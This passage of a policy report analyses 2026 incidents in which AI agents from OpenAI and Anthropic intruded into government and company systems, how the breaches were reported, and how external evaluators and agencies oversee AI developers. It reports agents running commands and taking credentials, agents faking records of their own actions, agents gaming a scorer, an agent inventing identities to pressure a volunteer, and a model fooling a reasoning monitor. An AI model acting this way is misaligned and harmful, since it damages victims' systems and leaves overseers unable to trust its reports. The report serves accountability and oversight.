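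It will also specify which teams must take part in a response. This addresses what went wrong on 5 July, when security leaders were handling a problem that an alignment researcher might have understood better. Adding teams risks free-riding, since each may wait for another to stop the test. As a partial safeguard, OpenAI is working on a system that would automatically end an evaluation if the people it pages do not respond.

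The third change is to clarify decision rights, including who may pause a test, isolate a system and approve a restart. The right to approve a restart may matter most. Before the tests resumed on 7 July, OpenAI could have required a named person to explain why the agents had attacked the server and why they would not do it again. OpenAI had an explanation for how the agents got in, but trying to answer why they attacked would have shown how little the leaders knew about the message board.

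People with the right to stop a model also need a way to do it, so OpenAI is building tools to find and halt evaluations across the company by type of task or agent. In September, staff took more than two hours to stop the model that sent questions to an outside chatbot, an early sign that the company still had much work to do.

The protocol does little about the missed connection of 17 July. It covers who decides whether to notify affected companies, but OpenAI cannot notify a victim if it does not know it caused the attack. The Frontier Governance Framework already counts news reports as a way to detect incidents, so OpenAI could require staff to compare any public report of an attack by AI agents with the logs of its own tests. Victims could help by privately asking the owner of any computer that appears in their evidence to explain its activity.

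## How news of an incident reached the governments affected

In Australia, unlike in the Hugging Face case, OpenAI told the government at least 29 days after learning that one of its agents had broken into a government website.

The website belonged to Services Australia, which runs Medicare, the national health insurance system. On 23 November 2026, at a senator's request, government services minister Katy Gallagher gave parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the breach. The timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws on these documents and makes this the best-recorded case of news of an AI incident passing from a developer to a government.

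### A question about skin medicines

In June, OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model that it did not intend to release. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026), which reproduces much of the company's later statement, reports that one of the model's tasks was to research how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. The model was supposed to use published statistics but had trouble finding the figure.

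It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a federal statistics agency. Then, between about 4 and 5 a.m. on Friday 19 June, it turned to Services Australia's Medicare statistics portal. There it found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password.

Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese gave the date as 18 June. The two dates are consistent, because early Friday in eastern Australia was still Thursday in the United States.

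### Where the 92 days went

Services Australia received OpenAI's email 83 days after the breach. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach about nine days later.

| Stage | Australian dates | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Breach to OpenAI's internal record | 19 June to 12 August | Up to 54 days |
| Internal record to email | 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days |
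| Email sent to email read | 10 to 11 September | About 36 hours |
| Email read to flaw confirmed | 11 to 15 September | 4 days |
| Flaw confirmed to prime minister's office told | 15 to about 19 September | About 4 days |

OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August but may have found it earlier. If so, the first stage was shorter than 54 days and the second was longer than 29 days by the same amount.

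OpenAI found the breach only because the Hugging Face attack, which it recognised as its own on 20 July, prompted it to search its old records. The search had not begun for about 31 of the first 54 days. It then took at most 23 days to find the Medicare case, which is not obviously slow for a review of billions of training and evaluation runs. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) puts the cost of the continuing review at more than $500,000 a day. Monitoring the model while it worked could have saved most of those 54 days.

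The 29-day wait before the email is harder to defend. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. Yet the email was only five paragraphs long, and an important claim in it proved wrong. It said OpenAI's review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, such as passwords or access keys. According to a statement published 18 days later, which Gibson reproduces, the model had retrieved credentials. An agency needs to know this quickly so that it can replace the credentials.

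The first notice was still unreliable after a month of investigation. OpenAI could have sent a short warning in August and corrected it later, as Kwon accepted when he said "it is better to inform even with partial information". The company had reported the software flaw to JFrog much more quickly in July, but it could make that report without admitting that it had broken into anybody's systems.

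### A break-in reported as a software flaw

OpenAI sent its email at 2:42 a.m. on Thursday 10 September to an address Services Australia uses for security tips from the public. The agency's cybersecurity team found it during a "daily sweep" at 2:12 p.m. on Friday. A daily check should find a message within about 24 hours, so Thursday's sweep probably missed the email or did not happen. An email or phone call to the agency's 24-hour security operations centre might have saved a day and a half.

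The choice of inbox makes some sense, because OpenAI described the matter as a "security vulnerability" and outsiders commonly send reports of software flaws to such addresses. In *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*, White quotes Kwon's explanation that staff saw "a technical situation" and wanted to reach their technical counterparts. Kwon said that in retrospect they should have gone to government officials.

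This description also seems to have shaped what the agency did next. Staff who receive a report of a flaw check that it exists and repair it, but after a report of a break-in they also have to ask what the intruder took and who else needs to know. Services Australia began triage on Friday but didn't start its initial validation until Monday. Its chief information security officer then told other technology executives about "a potential vulnerability". The team confirmed the flaw on Tuesday 15 September.

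The same day, the agency told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence and cybersecurity agency. *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a Bot Mutiny blog post, cites the Guardian's reporting for that date. If the date is right, the directorate learned of the incident roughly four days before the National Cyber Security Coordinator. A standing rule to notify everyone on a fixed list at the same time would have removed that gap.

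Like OpenAI, Services Australia chose to establish the facts before passing on the news. The five-paragraph email had offered a briefing and supporting evidence, but according to Bot Mutiny the agency first contacted OpenAI for details on 22 September, twelve days after the email arrived. Gallagher said the government had not been confident it knew what the agent had been doing until a technical briefing that day. The agency would probably have established the facts sooner if it had asked for the briefing on 11 September.

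A strict reporting deadline for OpenAI would have shortened the total delay less than faster detection would have. If the company had sent its email three days after its internal record, the prime minister's office would have heard after 66 days instead of 92, assuming the government still took nine days. If OpenAI had spotted the breach within a day and nothing else had changed, the office would have heard after 39 days. The government's nine days were a tenth of the delay in this case, but they would be nearly all of it if a developer reported a break-in as soon as it happened.

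### Who had a duty to tell whom

Australian law imposed no general duty to report AI incidents. As of the hearing on 6 October, the government was still considering mandatory reporting of those related to cybersecurity.

Some older rules come close to requiring such notice. Under the Privacy Act, an organisation must tell the privacy regulator and the people affected if a breach of personal information it holds is likely to cause serious harm. Services Australia held the data, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached anyone's personal records, so the Act probably didn't require either of them to give notice. Operators of critical infrastructure must report serious cyber incidents that affect their own assets, within 12 hours in the worst cases, but a statistics portal probably doesn't qualify as critical infrastructure. Government security policy also directs federal agencies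 to report significant cyber incidents to the Signals Directorate, and Services Australia did so once it had confirmed the flaw.

These duties fall on the organisation that suffers the breach, which can report only what it has noticed. OpenAI therefore had no clear legal duty to report the break-in, even though it knew about it and Services Australia did not. At the hearing, Kwon agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email.

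Privacy Commissioner Carly Kind took a different view of the law in general, saying that AI companies calling for more regulation may not "know the extent to which they are regulated already" and that cybersecurity rules apply directly to them. She may well be right about how developers must protect their own systems and the data they hold, but whether they must warn the owner of a system their model has entered is a separate question.

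The government is looking into whether OpenAI committed a criminal offence through the intrusion itself. Computer crimes usually require intent, however, and Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles has called the agent's behaviour unintended. The possibility of charges also gives a company a reason to consult its lawyers before contacting a victim, which could delay notice.

### Other government websites

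The Medicare portal was one of four Australian sites in OpenAI's statement of 28 September. Three days earlier, the company had disclosed that its agents had interacted with US government sites in unexpected ways, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data* (2026). The US sites included two belonging to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. In *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website*, DiMolfetta (2026) also reports an attempted intrusion at the Education Department.

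| Government body | What OpenAI's agents did |
|---|---|
| Services Australia | Ran commands, wrote files, and took internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics |
| New South Wales crime statistics bureau | Obtained configuration data, job records and logs through a public mapping tool |
| Victorian health department | Used an exposed access key to get settings and aggregate survey results |
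| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | Downloaded statistics that appear to have been public; failed to bypass access controls |
| US Securities and Exchange Commission | Accessed public information on two sites |
| US Census Bureau | Accessed data |
| US Education Department | Tried to hack a website |

The public heard about the Medicare breach from Australia's prime minister and about the American cases from OpenAI. The company said it had found no use of SEC credentials, no access to non-public SEC information and no sign that the agents had compromised the SEC's systems. By the next day, the SEC and the Commerce Department, which includes the Census Bureau, had also said that the agents exposed no private data. Elliott and Huo (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI agents probed federal websites without the company's knowledge*, still describe the access as unauthorised. Both descriptions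 can be true, because an agent can reach public data by a route the site's owner does not allow.

The American cases came to light through OpenAI's review, but it is unclear when the company told each agency and whether any of them had already noticed. The agencies had some reason to watch for such incidents, because former officials had warned in August that autonomous agents might accidentally intrude on government systems. An attempted hack at the Education Department could have set off an alarm, but an agent reading public SEC pages would be much harder to tell from the many ordinary programs that do the same. A release of the agencies' emails, like the one in Australia, could show what they knew. The White House's demand that companies report incidents came two weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, so it did not affect how these cases were reported.

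Some of the incidents also show that it can be hard to decide what a developer should report. OpenAI said it was unclear how accessible the information from the Victorian system should have been, because that depended on the health agency's policies. In such cases, a developer may have to ask the site's owner before it can tell whether there was a breach. If a rule covered only confirmed unauthorised access, the developer could delay reporting by not asking.

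Only OpenAI could see from the start that its agents had targeted several Australian government sites. A federal agency or state department that heard only about its own site might reasonably have treated the case as a minor oddity. By the October hearing, the number of Australian sites had risen to at least five, and OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide. Kwon said the company had learned to use channels that would inform several parts of a government.

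### The apology and Australia's response

Albanese made the Medicare breach public in New York on 23 September, after a phone call with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. He said the company had taken "way too long" and its way of notifying the government was unacceptable. Marles, then acting prime minister, called the delay "utterly unacceptable", according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026).

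Marles said that Altman did not mention the breach when they met earlier in September, according to Guardian reporting relayed by Bot Mutiny. Altman may not have known about it. Kwon conceded that communication inside OpenAI about the breach "could have been much better". The company had similar trouble with internal warnings earlier in the summer.

Ministers said less about their own nine days. The documents show that government staff worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before Canberra was ready. The prime minister's office knew for about four days before Albanese spoke publicly. That was a reasonable time to prepare, but it illustrates a drawback of telling more people, since each may have their own reasons to control when the news comes out.

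OpenAI made its first full apology in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and acknowledged that it should have handled its response better. Albanese replied that OpenAI had been constructive and open since the breach became public (Xinhua, *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic declined to send executives to a Senate hearing planned for 1 October, citing short notice, and the hearing did not go ahead. On 6 October Kwon appeared before the parliamentary inquiry in Altman's place and apologised again.

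Pearlman (2026) reports in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* that OpenAI told the inquiry it would now notify affected parties immediately, update them regularly, monitor the training of new models more closely and search its records back to November 2025. Closer monitoring addresses the longest stage of the delay, which received less attention than the late email. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, said his company would have notified the government "within a matter of days or sooner". That claim is untested in Australia, because Anthropic says it has found no unauthorised access to government systems there.

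*Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (Kobie, 2026) reports that the government set up a taskforce to investigate the incident, review AI-related cyber incidents and consider whether anyone had committed an offence. Albanese said the inquiry would also examine why Australia's own security agencies had not detected the breach. Government agencies carried out a separate "rapid review".

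The breach strengthened the government's case for an AI safety law, planned for 2027, but the push for regulation began earlier. In July, before OpenAI had found the breach, a policy release on Anthony Albanese's website already included a promise of an "enforceable social licence for AI". OpenAI and Anthropic both say they would welcome mandatory incident reporting. A law requiring it would need to specify who receives the reports as well as the deadline, because otherwise a company could comply by emailing the same inbox sooner.

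### If the agent had taken something worse

The direct harm was small. Marles said the agent had reached aggregated medical statistics that were "not particularly sensitive", and that the information had since become public. The government closed the portal, which researchers had used heavily, and moved the data to more secure systems.

Marles also said that the system had not been "in any way compromised". This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's later account, in which the model ran commands on the server, wrote files and retrieved credentials. OpenAI knew about the hole in the government server at least 29 days before the server's owner did, and during that time anyone else who found it could have used it.

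If the agent had instead copied patients' records, a month's delay might have made little difference to the patients as long as the copies stayed in OpenAI's logs. If the agent had posted the records on a public website, every day would have mattered, and Services Australia would also have had to pass the news on to the patients. Australia's national auditor, ANAO, has found Services Australia only "partly effective" in managing the privacy of its clients' information, with deficiencies in areas including reporting.

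There would be even less time to respond if the intruder were still active. In July, OpenAI's agents read hundreds of the company's own secrets within hours, so the 36-hour delay in reading the email would be far too long.

A more serious breach would probably have shortened some of the delay. OpenAI believed that no patient records were involved, and both it and Services Australia may have taken their time for that reason. But however serious the breach, OpenAI could not have acted before discovering it, and an email to the same inbox would have waited just as long. People also have to understand how serious a breach is before they can respond accordingly, and OpenAI's first notice, after 29 days of checking, was still wrong about the credentials.

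## What external evaluators can see, publish and stop

Services Australia relied on OpenAI's account of the Medicare breach, which was at first wrong about the credentials. An external evaluator that had read OpenAI's logs could have given a second account. But developers decide which logs an evaluator reads, and usually have a say in what it publishes.

Until recently, most outside testing happened shortly before release. OpenAI describes giving outside laboratories early versions of a model and letting them use their own methods. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier. Some of the worst risks appear while a company uses a model internally, and many depend on the monitoring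 around the model.

Apollo's remedy is the *embedded assessor*, an external evaluator whose staff work inside the developer with nearly the same access as employees. Apollo does this work itself, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the events of May to July support its argument.

### The terms on offer

Anthropic announced in October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had started giving METR employee-like access. It also works with SecureBio and Accenture on narrower terms. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR employees have company equipment and much the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.

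OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months looking for attempts by models to subvert controls on themselves or their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviours such as deception.

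The table compares these arrangements with METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face attack and with the work of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI).

| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July and August | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's embedded assessors | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Records that OpenAI supplied; talks with nine researchers | Internal tools, much like Anthropic's risk staff | On site, within agreed limits | Models, some with safety filters off |
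| Scope | Seven questions about one attack | Risk assessments | Agreed with each assessor | Dangerous abilities, such as hacking |
| Payment | None, but about $400,000 in computing credits | None, but free use of models | METR takes none, by its own policy | Public funds |
| Developer's right to redact | Any non-public information except the basic terms | Set categories, as announced in October; any non-public information in METR's November reports | Confidential information | Detailed terms not public |
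| Publication | One joint report | METR publishes; Anthropic has no veto | Assessors publish; OpenAI may ask for a delay | AISI publishes some findings |
| Duty to tell a government | None announced | None announced | None announced | Part of government |
| Power to stop a release | None | None | None | None |

OpenAI's terms are narrower than its chief executive promised. In September, Sam Altman pledged to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the pilot and the choice of assessors. He says the pilot does not meet Altman's pledge but plausibly meets the weaker commitment in September's voluntary pact with the White House.

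A narrow scope does less harm if the public knows how narrow it is. Apollo secured OpenAI's permission to explain the conditions and limits of its work, so readers should be able to tell whether a finding of no problems came from a full evaluation or a partial one. Apollo's scope also covers training, testing and internal use, the stages at which OpenAI's agents went wrong in 2026. The short visits are a bigger weakness than the scope, because a six-week visit that ended in early May would have missed the message board entirely.

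### Six days at OpenAI

Two METR employees and one Redwood researcher, who was on contract to METR, carried out METR and Redwood's investigation. They agreed terms with OpenAI on 29 July and planned to spend two days on site. OpenAI invited them back twice in August, for a total of six days.

OpenAI defined the period as 26 June to 13 July, from the day agents first took administrator control of the internal server to the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. Almost all the records Wijk and colleagues reviewed were from 7 July or later. That period suits a study of the attack, but it leaves out late May, when an OpenAI team saw the message board, and 19 July, when agents were reading OpenAI's own secrets.

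The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, the company's own investigation and its planned remedies. The team did not examine how the behaviour arose in training or whether it was part of a broader pattern. Wijk and colleagues note that they did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication and could not vouch for it.

Six of the seven questions resembled ones METR had already proposed for investigations of this kind. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the hacking test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The investigators concluded that it had, because many of its tasks were impossible to solve as intended, which led agents to look for ways to cheat. An outside answer on why staff let the test continue in June would have been at least as useful as this finding, but that question was out of scope.

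The investigation found that, within four hours of the board's first message, agents had worked out how to generate the answer to any task, but they believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained it. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. They also found that agents had faked the record of some of their own commands in about 7% of the transcripts. The fakes they found were all small, obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones.

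The return visits greatly improved the evidence. At first OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had chosen by searching for signs of intrusion. A sample chosen that way can't show how many of the agents on the board joined the attack. On the third visit, the investigators received nearly 1,200 transcripts from a simple search for agents that had used the board. They then picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. They estimated that their transcripts covered well over 95% of the board's activity, so they did not have to rely on OpenAI's word about coverage.

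The external evaluators could not run the unreleased model that carried out most of the attack, and OpenAI said its own researchers could not either. The evaluators could ask OpenAI for data but could not search its systems themselves. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained enough control to alter it, so the evaluators could not rule out tampering, though they thought it unlikely.

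### What OpenAI cut, and what the investigators held back

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except its basic scope and terms. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. The cuts they note include some details of how OpenAI had trained and used the main model. Their private report to the company contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts of agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so they paraphrased some of the others.

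OpenAI also commented on the draft, and the investigators changed some of its structure, emphasis and tone in response. They also knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and they say this affected their judgement calls during drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, but readers cannot tell which sentences would have been blunter if the investigators had had a legal right of access.

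Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too close to AI companies and has too few staff, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. As evidence of closeness, the essay quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify some of METR's staff.

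Gyges is right that embedded evaluators lack the authority of resident bank examiners, to whom Anthropic compares them. A bank examiner works for an agency that can order a bank to change. METR is closer to the FDIC in 2006, which needed another body's permission to examine Washington Mutual. Whether the evaluators are independent enough is harder to settle. Social ties could make them too gentle, but may also help them get candid answers from staff. METR has since disagreed with Anthropic in public, which is some evidence that the ties have not silenced it.

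### An OpenAI model examines OpenAI's agents

Most of the transcripts were far too long for three people to read, often running to many millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. Wijk and colleagues therefore gave much of the analysis to agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and these agents produced well over a thousand pages. About 5% of the agents involved in the attack ran on the same model.

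The investigators describe several mistakes. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The automated search for faked commands missed those of the agent that had founded the main message board.

The investigators also worried that the analysis agents might be biased. One of the attacking agents had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description. The first analysis agent did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second suggested that the first might have overstated the act's seriousness, partly because the other attacking agents had approved it. The investigators found no specific case of the model lying to them, but they were not confident that they would have noticed.

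The investigators checked what they could by hand, and without AI they could not have studied so much material in six days. But relying on AI risked a common-cause failure, because their main tool might excuse the same behaviour as the agents it was examining. Running another developer's open-weight model on OpenAI's premises would have reduced that risk without sending confidential transcripts to a competitor, though the model might have made more mistakes of its own.

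OpenAI's control over the tools also had more ordinary effects. Its filters against hacking interfered with the analysis until the company switched them off. By the last visit, it also let the team process ten times as much text per minute as on the first. OpenAI was generous in both cases, but a less cooperative developer could slow an investigation down without refusing any request for documents.

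### The missing evidence at Anthropic

METR's stay at Anthropic was much longer. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff there from 12 August to 29 October. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at around twice its earlier rate, though they would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that AI itself caused most of the current acceleration.

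METR could publish these conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. METR had the right to reveal that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly how much evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's interpretation of it.

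Anthropic's concern is reasonable, because a detailed account of how a company speeds up its research could help rivals do the same. But the redaction right was broad, and METR's November reports describe it as covering any non-public information. In October, Anthropic had described redactions within set categories, with the company deciding what fell into them. METR had begun the work two months before the October announcement, which may explain the difference.

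The access did reveal a disagreement that outsiders could not have identified alone. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### Who was watching the tests of Claude

Outside evaluators can also create risks, because testing a dangerous ability means letting a model use it. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. All three break-ins happened during hacking exercises in a test environment built by an outside partner, Irregular.

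Anthropic told the models in their instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies, neither of which knew about the open connection. It says both could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly, and that live monitoring would have exposed the problem sooner. The case closely resembles the failure in which each body leaves a matter to the other, though Anthropic doesn't explain what each company had assumed.

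In one of the cases, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public library that Python programmers use. It stayed online for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. The library's automatic security system removed the package, but nobody traced it to Anthropic. The two victims that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions.

Anthropic looked for such cases only after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack on 21 July. It began reviewing transcripts on 23 July, stopped all its hacking tests that day, and identified the three cases on 24 July. It told Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. The response was fast, but the earliest intrusion dated from April, so the monitoring gap had lasted about three months.

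Anthropic's alignment assessment of September 2026 adds a fourth case, from January, which shows that the problem had lasted longer than previously known. It also occurred in an environment built by the same partner. An AI-assisted search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed it. Staff found the additional transcripts in August while assembling material for METR, which had not yet begun its investigation. Expecting an outside reader seems to have made them look more carefully, as it did the first inspectors in Cymek's letter-search experiment. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

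The company also withdrew part of its first explanation. In July it had treated the intrusions mainly as an operational failure, because the models said they believed the targets were simulated. By September it thought the models had interpreted the evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly. When researchers replayed the Mythos 5 case with stronger hints that the internet was real, the model's behaviour changed little until the evidence was unambiguous.

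One of Anthropic's newer monitors reads a model's written reasoning after the model has acted. In a trial, it missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's claim to be in a simulation misled the monitor too. Other monitors, which can block actions as they happen, caught the behaviour reliably, so Anthropic has some protection against this blind spot, provided it runs both kinds on every test.

METR's agreement to investigate the four cases is broader than the one it had at OpenAI. It runs for eight weeks, can be extended, and covers transcripts from outside the dates of the incidents. Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with the investigators. Anthropic has also set security requirements for partners that test unreleased models without safeguards. It says it is approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone". That is a sensible response to the problem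 of two companies relying on each other, as long as Irregular does not check less as a result.

### A government tester's own incident

AISI had a similar problem at almost the same time. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, an agent invented several identities to pressure a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

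| | Irregular's tests of Claude | AISI's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Who set up the environment | Irregular, with instructions from Anthropic | AISI |
| Internet access | Open by mistake | Open on purpose |
| Monitoring during the test | No live monitoring of the logs | General security monitoring only |
| Who noticed | Anthropic, after OpenAI's disclosure | AISI's security team |
| Time until discovery | About three to seven months | Up to three days |

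AISI noticed because an agent sent data through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The evaluation team began checking within minutes, and AISI had stopped every run within an hour of the alert. One organisation had set up the test, was watching the network and could switch everything off, so the warning had to be passed on very few times. Luck also helped, because an agent that had not used Tor might have gone on for longer.

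The dates suggest that a warning from Anthropic to AISI might have helped. Anthropic stopped its own hacking tests on 23 July, and AISI's agents misbehaved between 25 and 28 July. Neither organisation's account mentions a private warning in those days. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, so a warning might not have changed the set-up, but it would have been a good reason to watch Mythos 5 live. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) treats the two sets of incidents as separate. They did have separate causes, but anyone about to test the same model faced the same danger from both.

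AISI now plans to monitor tests as they run and to require a justification for internet access.

### Do several evaluators make several checks?

Outside evaluation depends on very few people. METR took part in the Hugging Face investigation and studied the pace of research at Anthropic. It also has agreements to investigate Claude's intrusions and to work inside OpenAI, and AISI wants it to review the British incident. A weakness in METR's methods could affect conclusions about two leading developers and a government tester at once.

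The developers' control over access is a second source of shared error. Four assessors at OpenAI will provide much less than four independent checks if each sees only the records that the company thinks are relevant, because all four would miss an unrecorded conversation or a forgotten server. The assessors also study different topics, so one is unlikely to catch what another misses. But Transluce could discover that a test everyone relies on doesn't measure deception well, which a second team repeating the test would never find.

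Evaluators can partly avoid this problem by checking how evidence is supplied as well as what it contains. One such check, at OpenAI, was to trace random messages back to their authors. METR reports that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. Neither method relied on the developer knowing in advance what was missing.

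### Whether a finding reaches somebody who can act

Good findings do not always lead to action. In early 2026, METR examined the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that these agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which they operate without permission, though not to make them highly robust. METR published the report in May, about two months before the attack on Hugging Face. Its warning was general and did not identify a particular server, so it might not have prevented the attack even if OpenAI had taken it very seriously. METR also could not require OpenAI to respond.

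An embedded assessor should be able to give earlier and more specific warnings. If one had seen the message board in late May, it could have told OpenAI's staff the same day. That would have helped only if the person it told had the right to pause the tests. Agreements with embedded assessors should therefore specify who receives an urgent finding and how quickly that person must answer. A right to publish is a poor substitute in an emergency, particularly when the developer can ask for a delay.

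For slower dangers, publication can alert people outside the company, but redaction limits what they can do in response. After METR's November report, Liam Byrne, who chairs the British parliament's committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the full version. Anthropic declined on 4 December because the report contained commercially sensitive material. The same day, Byrne (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He accepted the case for not publishing trade secrets, but argued that it did not justify withholding them from a committee that would read them in private. If Anthropic agrees, the committee will be able to question ministers about evidence that few outsiders have seen, but it will have no power to make Anthropic change anything.

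## Proposals that coordinate the existing bodies

Byrne's committee can't make Anthropic change anything, but other public bodies have stronger powers and could use what the committee learns. Some reforms would keep each body's existing powers and change what the bodies must tell each other, how quickly, and who settles their disagreements. These reforms require less legislation than creating a new regulator, and sometimes none.

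### Consultation, agreements, joint rules and the president

Freeman and Rossi doubted that merging agencies would end their overlap. They grouped the alternatives into four types: consultation, written agreements between agencies, joint rules, and coordination by the president.

If the US Commerce Department wanted to force a model off the market, as it did with two Anthropic models in 2026, a duty to consult would require it to send a draft order to the Pentagon and the NSA, give them three days to comment, and answer any objection in writing. In an emergency, it could act first and consult within a week. Consultation would at least have made Commerce and the Pentagon consider each other's conflicting demands about Anthropic's guardrails. Consultation mainly addresses conflicting instructions, but it can also bring together information that separate agencies hold.

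In a well-known example, the Endangered Species Act requires a federal agency planning a project such as a dam to consult wildlife officials if the project may affect a protected species. Jacob Malcom and Ya-Wei Li, then at the conservation group Defenders of Wildlife, examined about 88,000 consultations from 2008 to 2015 and found that none had stopped a project. The count does not show why. Agencies may have improved their plans early because they expected questions, or wildlife officials may have been too timid.

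An agency can also satisfy a duty to consult without learning much. The June order on AI required consultation with the Commerce Department, yet the White House kept the department's testers at CAISI out of meetings between agencies. A better rule would name the office that holds the test results and require the agency to reply in writing to that office's comments.

Written agreements can be more specific than a statute. The UK's AI Security Institute and the EU's AI Office could sign one that names a duty officer on each side, lists the findings that count as urgent, and sets how many hours each side has to call the other. This would address late and misdirected warnings. The institute would first have to make sure its agreements with developers let it share its findings.

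A bad agreement between agencies can be worse than none. The FDIC's agreement with Washington Mutual's supervisor required the FDIC to show that a bank was in trouble before sending extra examiners. Courts also seldom enforce such agreements, so an agency that ignores one risks little more than embarrassment. Publishing the agreements increases that risk. In 2012 the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises federal agencies on procedure, drew on Freeman and Rossi's work and recommended publishing those with broad policy implications.

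An agreement can also set a time limit for disputes. If an agreement had required the Washington Mutual dispute to go to headquarters after five days, senior officials would have received it about three weeks earlier.

Joint rules go further and give companies one set of definitions and deadlines. The EPA and the highway safety regulator finished their first joint rule on car emissions and fuel economy in 2010, less than a year after President Obama announced the plan. A joint rule on AI incidents would reduce inconsistency between agencies, which Kalmenovitz and colleagues found more costly to companies than duplication. But no American agency has general power to write binding rules for frontier models, so for now the agencies could jointly issue only guidance.

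The president can settle disputes that departments can't, including the one between Commerce and the Pentagon over Anthropic. The Super Intelligence Force is the body most likely to do this, but its brief is very wide. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that it will reach out to consumers, religious organisations and infrastructure operators as well as AI companies.

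Its early record on coordination is poor, because developers soon had two federal channels for reporting the same incident. Coordination also fell short after the explosion in West, Texas. The president ordered agencies to coordinate, but auditors still found chemical programmes fragmented eight years later.

Central coordination also gives the White House more opportunity to suppress an unwelcome finding. Its defenders can answer that somebody has to choose between departments, and that the president is accountable to voters for the choice. That is a good reason to let the White House settle conflicting orders, but not to route every warning through it.

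### A lead agency or a single contact point

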